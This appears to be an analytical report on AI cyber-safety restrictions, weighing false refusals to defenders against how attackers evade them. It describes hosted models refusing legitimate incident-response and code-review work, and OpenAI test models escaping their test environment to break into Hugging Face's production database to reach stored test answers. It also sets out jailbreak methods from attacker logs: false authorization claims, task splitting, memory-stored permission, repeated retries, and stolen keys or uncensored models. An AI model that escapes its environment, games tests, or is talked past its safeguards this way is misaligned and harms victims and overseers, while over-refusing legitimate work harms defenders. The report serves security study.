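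Complaints soon followed Fable 5's release in June 2026. A user quoted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* wrote that every one of their questions went to the weaker Opus 4.8, although they were researching software security and not attacking anything. Li and colleagues cite reports that the model refused to read security materials and write defensive code. Willison quotes a more precise account from the security researcher Katie Moussouris. Researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones, and it refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues". Fable 5.1 permits such reviews, so the same request should now be more likely to succeed.

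In August, Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, not just Anthropic's. But people who are blocked have more reason to write about it than people who get an answer, so complaints can show which kinds of work are refused but not how often.

The existing measurements each cover something narrower or broader than defensive work. In the seconds0 test, Fable 5 received fifteen multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects. Its filters blocked none of the computer security questions and all fifteen high-school biology questions. With only fifteen questions, zero blocks is still compatible with a true block rate of up to about 18%. The questions tested textbook knowledge and required a single-letter answer, which is very different from asking for help with a suspicious program. The test does suggest that Fable 5's filters did not react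 to the subject of computer security itself. The test is undated, and Anthropic can change the filters at any time.

Jordan's figures cover a newer model, Opus 5. On a general test made of harmless requests that look dangerous, its classifier blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The test isn't specific to security, and its requests were chosen because they were likely to cause false refusals, so these rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. But the classifier caused most of the blocking on this test, so a study that tests only the model could miss most of the false refusals.

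Anthropic's own figures mostly compare one model with another. Anthropic reports that its smaller model Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Fable 5.1, the company announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its security filters than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes this figure but then restates it as 60% fewer false positives. Interventions also include correct blocks, so a filter that caught fewer attackers would intervene less too. Anthropic does say separately that false positives fell. Part of the drop in interventions may also come from Anthropic's decision to permit searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Nobody can work out how many interventions remain without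 knowing how many there were before the change.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests in one test. Those requests involved advanced work such as building chains of exploits, so the figure doesn't measure how often a hospital's incident responder would be refused. These results support the claim that false refusals continue, but none of them gives the share of ordinary defensive requests that a current hosted model refuses or shows how often a typical security team encounters a false refusal.

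### When a refusal is a clue

A restriction meant to stop attackers can sometimes point defenders to a problem when it blocks a request. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery." For example, if a team asks a model to review a program one function at a time and the model discusses every function except one, the team has a reason to look at that one first.

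A blocked request is a stronger clue that code has an exploitable flaw when the filter rarely blocks harmless code. Suppose that 1 function in 100 has an exploitable flaw, and that the filter blocks 80% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones. About 14% of the blocked functions would then have a flaw, compared with 1% of all functions. If the filter blocked only 0.5% of the sound functions, the figure would rise to about 62%. Reducing false refusals therefore makes each remaining block more informative, both to defenders and to attackers who can submit the same code.

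## Refusals during live attacks

The students in the Scale AI study were defending competition systems. In July 2026, hosted models refused similar requests from a company that had just suffered a real break-in, and critics of AI restrictions have cited the case since.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to July 9–13. It started when Hugging Face's systems automatically processed a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws to run the intruder's code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gained fuller control of the machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud systems, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts.

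Besides closing the two flaws, the team had to find out which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its roughly 17,600 actions had done damage. Most of the actions had failed. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident, writes for SANS that the evidence was also full of the intruder's monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

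The team used AI agents to analyse the log. They first tried hosted models, but the work involved sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models in its first account, on July 16. In a longer report on July 27, it named Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on the company's own machines. It then reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said that using AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

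Hugging Face didn't yet know who had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their refusals for the test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production database because the test answers were stored there.

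According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure gives no figure for how long blocked requests delayed the team before it switched to GLM-5.2. Its phrase about hours instead of days compares AI analysis with the usual kind, not GLM-5.2 with the hosted models.

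Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had already analysed the log. The blocked requests, the switch and the analysis therefore all happened within a few days, and the refusals can account for only part of that time.

Some later accounts go further than Hugging Face did. TechNode (2026) wrote that the refusals "effectively stalled the forensic investigation" and that the hosted model blocked any request involving exploit techniques. Hugging Face reported neither. It said the models refused a large part of the work, which implies that they did some of it.

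Other accounts overstate GLM-5.2's role. The headline of TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* says it "contained" the rogue model, and Soni and Singh wrote that Hugging Face used it "to rein in" the agent. Hugging Face described using it to analyse the log. Since the team analysed the full log, the attack must have been over, or nearly over, when GLM-5.2 finished. The analysis could still help keep the intruder out, because it showed which credentials to replace.

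### What the case supports

The incident is good evidence for the critics' first premise, that restrictions block real defensive work, and shows that this can happen in an emergency. Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so these blocks were probably mistakes by its own standard. The name of a task is also a poor guide to the risk of refusal. Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, but Hugging Face's log was full of working attack code.

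The case does not show how easily criminals get round restrictions, because OpenAI had reduced the refusals itself. The intruder did not need to deceive a provider, steal an account or download an uncensored model. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", and wrongly supposed that it was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

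It also does not show that attackers have good substitutes for what providers withhold. OpenAI later said in a technical report that an internal research prototype was the main driver of the attack. Criminals had no access to that model, and according to Forlini, OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it.

Willison nevertheless calls the incident the strongest case yet that "the imbalance of model availability" is making it harder for people to secure their software. There was an imbalance, since OpenAI's models attacked without their usual refusals while the team investigating them couldn't get hosted models to read the evidence. But a developer can always run its own models without restrictions, whatever rules it sets for customers. The restrictions on customers made the response harder but didn't help the intruder.

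The case also partly supports the providers. With their refusals reduced, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws and broke into another company's production systems, which is the kind of ability providers say they need to restrict. But the incident can't show whether the normal safeguards would have prevented the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center points out that the test measured the most the models could do, which is very different from how a model behaves for customers with its safeguards on.

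Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, which is a reason to discount its advice to keep an open model ready. Its caveat that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models is more credible because it goes against that interest. OpenAI contributed to the July 27 report, which makes the account of the break-in more reliable, but OpenAI had no direct knowledge of what Anthropic's models refused.

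### What a refusal costs a responder

The harm from a delay depends on which work has to wait. Hugging Face could close the two flaws without fully analyzing the log, but it needed the analysis to learn which credentials the intruder had taken. An intruder with working credentials can come back. A team that can't wait can replace every credential and rebuild every suspect machine, but this disrupts more of the business. Even with the analysis, Hugging Face began replacing credentials more widely as a precaution, and Lee reports that it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell the leftover test code from real rootkits.

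Asking the provider for an exemption may take too long to help. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days, while techtipsy complains of a wait of several business days for an answer from Anthropic. Lee writes that "an exception process is not a fallback" and advises security teams to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. He admits he is promoting his own post-mortem, which makes the same recommendation. SANS Internet Storm Center also suggests testing response tools on real malicious files in advance.

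Logs are especially likely to trigger a filter because one request can contain many actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the 17,600 actions would trigger the filter, scattered at random, and that the team sends the log in batches of 100. About 63% of batches (1 − 0.99^100) would contain at least one, so the filter would block about 112 of the 176. With batches of 10, the team would lose only about 10% of the log, but it would get about 168 refusals instead of 112, which could make the provider more suspicious of the account.

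Attack commands in a real log tend to cluster, so the filter would block fewer batches, but these would contain much of the most important evidence. A model that read only the remaining batches could write a plausible history of the attack that left out how the intruder got in. A team whose model refuses only part of the work therefore has to track which parts are missing.

The replacement model may also be weaker. For Hugging Face, this loss was probably small. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's usual fallback, so Hugging Face would have had a model of similar quality even if Opus had accepted all the work that Fable refused. A team whose only alternative is a much smaller model would lose more, and in an investigation it may not notice the model's mistakes until later. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't report how accurate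 GLM-5.2's analysis was.

Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems. If the company had sent a log to Fable 5, Anthropic would have kept a copy of those credentials for 30 days. Some companies would prefer a local model for this job even if hosted models never refused it.

Finally, a provider could suspend a responder's account because of the malware in an investigation, though Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a provider flagging its account. The risk is greatest for a company that uses one account for everything, because its programmers could lose their coding tools just when they need to repair the damage.

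### OpenCode and a one-line fix

In October 2026 attackers targeted OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached one of the company's older systems on the night of October 16. The breach affected OpenCode Console, a service where teams store the keys that give them access to hosted models. The next morning OpenCode emailed the affected customers, 1.4% of Console's users, and told them to revoke their keys. On October 18 co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get into OpenCode's systems "non stop" for 48 hours.

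Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, introduces the case as a repeat of what happened at Hugging Face. OpenCode's team reportedly got help from AI models until the models began to refuse, and then had to obtain less restricted access before it could continue. If so, the refusals came at a worse moment than Hugging Face's did, because a team that is refused at the start can look for another model, whereas OpenCode's had already come to rely on the models it was using. The provider also seems to have been willing to allow the work once it knew who was asking. In that case, the refusals mainly delayed the team while the attack was still going on.

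What the attackers did is less clear. Forlini writes that a hacker used an autonomous AI model to attack OpenCode, and that the attackers broke into users' accounts and spent their money. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", and the reported losses, as high as $1,700, come from users' posts. The company linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack", which means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model, but didn't explain the link. If the company is right, the attackers wanted access to hosted models to copy them, which is different from wanting the models' help with hacking.

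On November 19, 2026, techtipsy described a case in which safeguards stopped Claude Code's work on a one-line security fix, though no attack was under way. News of hackers tampering with refrigerators in Estonia had prompted him to ask Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. He then used open-weight models hosted in the European Union, such as GLM 5.3, to confirm that the flaw was real, repair it and check the repair. An experienced engineer could presumably have typed one line himself, so the help he missed most was probably with the testing.

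He had run into such blocks before. When someone publishes an exploit for software he uses, he asks Claude whether an attacker could adapt it to work against his own services. Claude refuses and points him to an older model, which he says also resists. Under Anthropic's categories, blocking the fix looks like a mistake, but adapting a published exploit is close to the exploit development that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A more accurate filter would solve only the first problem.

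The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the security of its own program, OpenWorker. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the task to a weaker model. Like techtipsy, Ng's team was looking for flaws before anyone attacked, so it had time to try something else.

### How common such refusals are

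Like the complaints about Fable 5, these cases can't show how often refusals disrupt the response to an attack. Four published cases could come from forty teams that asked hosted models for help or from forty thousand. Counting articles doesn't help either, because dozens can retell the same incident. The cases also aren't fully independent, because publicity about one encourages people to report others. Ng presents his team's experience as its own version of Hugging Face's. Sacks brought the 15 Kimi K3 bug fixes into the same debate within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, according to SiliconANGLE.

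Refusals may also do more harm than the published cases suggest. Hugging Face's business is running AI models, and techtipsy and Ng's team also knew how to find an alternative. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have no second model and nobody who could set one up during an attack. It would probably go back to working by hand, and would be less likely to publish an account of it.

Companies that respond to break-ins for many clients could directly measure how often refusals interrupt their work. If one of them recorded whether this happened in each of 100 incidents where it used hosted models, it could estimate the share of such incidents that are interrupted to within about ten percentage points. If it also recorded how long each interruption lasted and what had to wait, it could distinguish brief annoyances from delays that gave an intruder more time.

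## How attackers get help from restricted models

The critics' third premise is that attackers can easily get around restrictions. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't show whether this is true, because OpenAI had reduced its own models' refusals beforehand. Better evidence comes from criminals and spies who used commercial models in 2025 and 2026. Some lied to the model about what they were doing, which can get past a refusal. Some worked through accounts they had stolen or bought from a reseller. A stolen account mainly hides the user's identity and leaves someone else with the bill.

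### The logs attackers left behind

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's instructions on the user's own computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of logs that attackers had exposed online by mistake, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* explains. The attackers had used the assistants to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for vulnerabilities, though some of the people looking for vulnerabilities may have been honest researchers.

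Cisco Talos concluded that the models' restrictions "did not provide much protection". Its researchers found no elaborate jailbreaks. Users often simply said they owned the target, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some users split a job across several sessions so that no single request looked like an attack. Others saved a blanket statement of permission in the assistant's memory, where it applied to every later session.

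*Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) describes a user who asked Google's Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini refused, but it helped after the user claimed to be in a competition. The user kept telling this story for several weeks to get help with phishing and break-ins. Google disabled the accounts and used the case to strengthen its filters and the model. Attackers went on to try other stories, and in May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and help them look for flaws in routers.

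### What the lies obtained

One operator in the Cisco Talos logs asked a model for tools for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines until it stops working. The operator claimed to be testing the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then wrote the tools. The operator, who seemed to know little about programming, later complained that the bots weren't connecting properly and mentioned Android TVs, nearly 2,000 of which were apparently already under the operator's control.

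The model now objected, and kept objecting while the operator insisted that the TVs were virtual machines. It had already supplied the basic tools. Its late objections still had some value, because the operator couldn't repair the software alone and had to argue with the model over each fix. Cisco Talos thinks the operator could start selling attacks, "assuming they can get the model to comply", but doesn't report that the operator has done so.

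A stricter model might have refused at the start, before the evidence that gave the operator away had appeared, but it would also have refused people who really were testing their own networks. In another case, the model already had the evidence. A man sending test emails to tens of millions of addresses asked whether this was legal. The model answered that the messages were close to phishing, since the recipients had never signed up for his service. When he replied that they were former users of his old website, the model dropped its objection and suggested, unprompted, that the other companies' names on the address lists were just internal labels. A better model could have caught his lie without refusing any honest customers.

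A Chinese-speaking operator told an AI assistant that the work was a hacking competition, but the targets appeared to be live services, including some streaming surveillance camera footage. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. It found recordings, some nearly a day long, that the operator could watch without an account, and built a player for them.

The study's best-known numbers come from a French-speaking attacker who used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a flaw in web software, into a tool for collecting passwords and access keys. The tool's target list held 9,180 hosts, and the attacker had collected data from 54 targets, or about 0.6%. The list was the tool's input, so the percentage doesn't show how often the tool worked against vulnerable machines. It is also unclear how often the model refused to help, if it ever did, because Cisco Talos recovered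 the attacker's instruction files and the stolen data but no conversation with the model.

### Where models refused, and where attackers failed anyway

Models often required proof of authorization when apparent beginners asked for help attacking companies in the hope of a bug bounty. One offered to confirm flaws that it could check by reading, but refused to change anything on a live system. A Brazilian operator, whose work may have been partly legitimate, asked a model to run an exploit against a production website. The model refused without written permission, and also refused to make a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. But in other conversations the same operator got help with password guessing after saying "it's my own site". The beginners also sometimes got help by repeating the words "bug bounty".

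Several of these refusals came when the wording of a request indicated that the target was somebody else's live system. A model can't check who owns a server that the request doesn't name. Attackers who met a firm refusal still had other options, and one switched to an uncensored model.

Many attackers then failed for reasons unrelated to restrictions. The Brazilian operator's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. The Chinese-speaking operator also tried to take over a server, but the exploit never worked. The bulk mailer's system broke down repeatedly, and the model spent much of its time repairing its own earlier changes. Axios reports that novices struggled to get beyond building tools. Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them.

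Anthropic's analysts seem to disagree. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score and found that the user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the score measures how concerning a case is, including its potential for harm, and they say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice can get a model to do alarming things and still fail in the attack, so both findings may be right.

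Less experienced people can also succeed, though. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and it stole personal data from an education company and a government agency. One of the students had already interned at a security company, so these were not complete beginners.

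### What the logs leave out

The Cisco Talos sample contains only people who left their files exposed. They may be less unusual than they sound. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that many early AI-assisted attacks include basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and prompts left in malware. In one attack, the model may have made up the bitcoin address. Still, careful attackers are probably missing from the sample, and they might be better at deceiving models or more inclined to avoid hosted ones.

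More seriously, nobody can calculate a success rate from the study. Cisco Talos says that most of the attackers got models to comply, but it doesn't give the number of attackers or count refused requests. Twenty successful lies could come from 25 attempts or from 2,000. The study may also underrepresent attackers who gave up after the first refusal, because their short logs make poor case studies.

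The logs probably contain little evidence about the strictest filters. Cisco Talos names the coding tools but generally not the version of the model behind them, and Fable 5 came out only two months before the study. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities. Those older or smaller models gave attackers help that Anthropic now intends Fable 5 to block. For example, a Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware each time a security product detected it.

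Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The new filters may have worked, but attackers may also have avoided these models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the hacking. Fable 5 was also available for less than three months of the period. So the evidence for the critics' third premise is strong for the models most people were using until mid-2026, but much weaker for those whose restrictions defenders now complain about most.

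### Why claims of permission seem to help attackers and hurt students

In the Scale AI study, student defenders who claimed authorization were refused more often than those who didn't, yet attackers in the Cisco Talos logs often got what they wanted by making the same sort of claim.

These findings conflict less than they seem. Models still answered more than three-quarters of the students' requests that included a claim, so examples of claims that worked would be easy to find. The claims may also have come at different points in the conversation. Axios reports that attackers often persuaded models with such claims after an initial refusal, when they had little to lose. A student who made the claim in a first message could lead the model to refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

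Persistence probably matters too. A student with an intruder on the network may ask once or twice and then do the job by hand, but an attacker can keep trying all week. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. Someone who tries ten times then has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.8^10). Repetition can therefore work even if claiming to have permission has no effect or makes each attempt slightly less likely to succeed. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that starting a new session and trying again had worked well enough for many attackers (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). He was talking about older, freely available models, whose safeguards he called easy to overcome. Hosted models may respond differently to repetition, and their providers can see the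 repeated attempts.

The models also differed, since the students used chat models from 2024 and the attackers used coding assistants that can carry out long tasks on their own. Newer models may be more likely to accept users' claims, and Anthropic has found that its models differ in this respect. Finally, the requests were different. If students mentioned permission mainly when they knew a request sounded bad, the claims would look counterproductive even if they had no effect. That can't fully explain the results for every model, since Gemma 4 produced fewer usable repairs when only the wording changed.

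Cisco Talos could use the attackers' logs to test whether persistence explains their success, because the logs record the order of events. It could count how many refusals came before each success, and how often plain repetition worked as well as a claim. Comparing the logs with the students' requests can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task, since both changed. To separate them, researchers could run an experiment that gives several models the same requests with and without a claim, sometimes in the first message and sometimes after a refusal. They would also repeat some refused requests word for word to see how many get through on a second try.

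If attackers succeed mostly because they keep trying, then refusals that vary from one attempt to the next are a poor restriction, because they stop the people who give up first. If the claims themselves work, developers could train models to ignore them, but that would hurt honest users. For example, one person in the logs had what looked like a genuine bug-bounty engagement, with written limits on which systems to test. The model helped throughout, and the researcher recorded more than 40 findings. A model that ignored such documents would probably have refused much of that work.

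### Stolen and resold accounts

Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who copies the key can use the account. Customers often accidentally leave keys in published code, mobile apps or websites, and criminals search for them. According to Anthropic, the thief can sell the key, run attacks at the owner's expense and make the activity look like the owner's.

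Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took AI keys from several of the companies they broke into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. He rotated among them, which mixed his requests in with the owners' ordinary traffic. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

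Attackers can also open accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes software that registers accounts automatically, gets past bot checks, and exploits free trials. Other software pools many accounts behind one connection. When a provider closes one account, the attacker moves to the next, and the provider sees only part of the operation in any one account.

Resellers offer the same convenience to people who don't want to steal or register anything themselves. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In a passage that Johnson quotes, the agency said the attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many used each. This gap is important for judging restrictions because a downloaded model can run without any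 filter, whereas a resold account on a hosted model is still subject to the provider's filters.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The tools gave the attackers speed and thoroughness at a low price. These attackers apparently did not need the rare abilities that providers most want to withhold, so blocking those abilities would have done little to stop them. Cutting off cheap access to hosted models might only have moved them to open-weight ones.

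Buying access from a reseller is risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that the requests went to a different model, while the group's software stole customers' passwords and keys for resale. Specialist criminal products can also be misleading. Security Affairs' *Google* describes Xanthorox, which was marketed as a private AI built for malware and phishing but ran on commercial and open-source tools. A criminal who pays for an unrestricted model may therefore get an ordinary one with its restrictions still on.

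### What the thief gets depends on the account

A thief who steals an ordinary hospital's API key faces the same Fable 5 classifiers as the hospital, and so still has to lie, split up the work or ask for something the filters allow. A long, harmless account history may help a little, since providers consider past behaviour when they review accounts. Otherwise, the theft only saves money and hides the thief's identity.

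The owner pays for the usage, as some OpenCode customers say they did, and may have to explain it. A provider that sees malware development coming from the hospital's key may also suspend the hospital's account before anyone works out what happened. That would be the right decision for everyone else, but it would add to the hospital's burden as a defender.

A verified account is much more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because its restrictions are looser. Suppose a thief sends 500 malicious requests. The hypothetical strict filter described earlier, which catches 99% of such requests, would let about 5 through on an ordinary account. All 500 would get through on a verified account with no such filter, making it as useful for this kind of work as about a hundred ordinary accounts. The gap is smaller if the thief can reword blocked requests or if the verified account keeps some filters,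 as most probably do. Still, a provider that loosens restrictions for verified users also has to protect their accounts better, for instance by requiring a hardware key, a small physical device, to sign in.

Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. His stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. He tried more than a dozen methods, and all failed.

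His effort is some evidence against the critics' fourth premise, that attackers have substitutes about as good as what providers withhold. If he had believed that, he would have had little reason to attack thirty companies. But he may have planned to sell the access, or overestimated what the new model could do. His failure shows only that this model was well protected against him.

### Time, exposure and closed accounts

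Restrictions slowed the denial-of-service operator, who had to argue with the model again for every repair. Cisco Talos does not report how many hours attackers lost this way. For most of the people in its logs, the delay seems to have been small compared with the work the model did for them.

Exposure can be more serious, because a provider that keeps its users' requests can use them to study an attack. Anthropic learned that one of the Chinese undergraduates was applying for an offensive hacking job, and at which company. It also learned the Russian espionage group's tools, its targets and one operator's nickname, and says it shares such information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Anthropic would not have had these users' requests if they had run a model on their own computers. Saxe predicted that attackers would avoid hosted models for this reason, but Axios reports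 that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed ones. They may have thought the better models were worth the risk, or not considered the risk at all. They may also be unrepresentative of other attackers, since they left their own logs exposed on the open internet.

How much the risk of exposure deters attackers depends on how often providers catch them, which can't be calculated from the providers' reports. Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that Anthropic had already caught and that had enough detail to classify. Cisco Talos found its attackers independently, so they could be compared with the accounts Anthropic caught. If, for example, Anthropic had already banned 40 of 100 Claude accounts in the exposed logs, it would be catching roughly 40% of careless attackers and presumably a smaller share of careful ones.

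Bans also have to come early enough to prevent harm. In one break-in Anthropic describes, the attacker went from first access to large-scale data theft in only hours, while the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month. Closing an account afterward may prevent the next attack, but it doesn't help the first victims. Providers have more time to act while an attacker is still preparing. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

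The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more users asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic has since added filters to its most capable models that block prohibited requests immediately, but filters of this kind also stop defenders in the middle of an investigation.

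Closing an account inconveniences an attacker who has only one, but hardly affects an attacker whose software opens new ones automatically. A security team usually has one account, in its own name and with its colleagues' work attached, and can't steal another if that one is suspended.

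## Unrestricted models that both sides can use

The attackers in the Cisco Talos logs and in Anthropic's reports mostly relied on a provider's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them, so the developer can't filter requests or close an account. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain such a model to comply, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

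The developer also cannot repair a model that people have already copied. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every user. If Z.ai trained its next GLM model to refuse more, existing copies of GLM-5.3 would not change. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, and Forkast points out that people can run them on machines with no network connection, where no one can monitor them. The UK's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

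### Three kinds of substitute

An attacker who wants fewer refusals can run an open-weight model that rarely refuses, run an uncensored model, or pay for a foreign developer's hosted service. These options differ in cost and in who can see the requests.

| | Open model that refuses little | Uncensored model | Foreign hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Buying or renting powerful computers | The same, plus a one-time cost for whoever alters the model | A fee for use |
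| Skill | Enough to run a very large model | The same, if someone else has altered it | Almost none |
| Quality | The developer's full model | Close to the original, sometimes slightly worse | The developer's full model |
| Refusals | Some, often easy to get round | Few or none | Up to the provider, which can add filters |
| Who can see requests | The user, and possibly a company that rents out the computers | The same | The provider |

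GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, belongs in the first column. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which doesn't compete with Z.ai, described the previous version's safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

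When an attacker can get past a model's refusals that easily, an uncensored version adds little for a single question. It is more useful for an agent working alone, because refusals add up over many requests, just as they do for defenders. At the low end of Anthropic's range, an agent that needs ten answers in a row would get all ten only about 1% of the time (0.64^10), unless it could try again. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay that, because others can copy the result.

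Running Kimi K3 costs more because its weights alone would fill the memory of ten data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes each. A gaming card usually has 32 gigabytes or less. Smaller models fit on cheaper machines but are worse at difficult tasks.

The best open-weight models are good enough to worry about, although the UK institute AISI found them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release publicly that spring, did so in 56. Longer attacks are harder, and GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen multi-stage scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular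 had recorded for an openly available model.

An attacker who uses a foreign hosted service doesn't need hardware to run the model. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its newest Kimi model through its apps and API. Moonshot can read the requests and close the account, just as Anthropic can, though a criminal in Europe may reasonably expect European police to have trouble getting the records. The same service is a poor choice for a company under attack, because the company would have to send its stolen credentials and details of its network to a foreign firm.

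### The attacker who changed models

One attacker in the Cisco Talos logs met firm refusals and switched to an uncensored model. The attacker, a Spanish speaker, had built an agent with the persona of "Alex, a black-hat pentester" (a penetration tester who works for criminal ends). The agent targeted Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service and in this case often handled cryptocurrency.

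The first model objected, and the operator spent a lot of time arguing with it. The uncensored model did the work quickly. After a period of guided practice, the agent went through a list of apps by itself and reported the flaws it found. In at least one app, it also copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. Cisco Talos doesn't say whether any money left the app.

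This case is the closest the logs come to a before-and-after comparison, because the attacker and the goal stayed the same while the model changed. It supports the critics' view that a refusal can delay an attacker but do little else. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the operator may have learned from the failed attempts, and the second model may have helped in ways besides not refusing. Cisco Talos names neither model, and its summary mentions only an uncensored "version", which could mean an altered copy of the first model or a different model altogether.

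Some of the flaws were also basic. For instance, developers had left a test mode in their apps that let the agent skip the login. A model can find flaws like that and still be useless against a well-defended browser. The case involves only one person, so it shows that switching can work but not how often attackers do it.

### Why other attackers stay with hosted models

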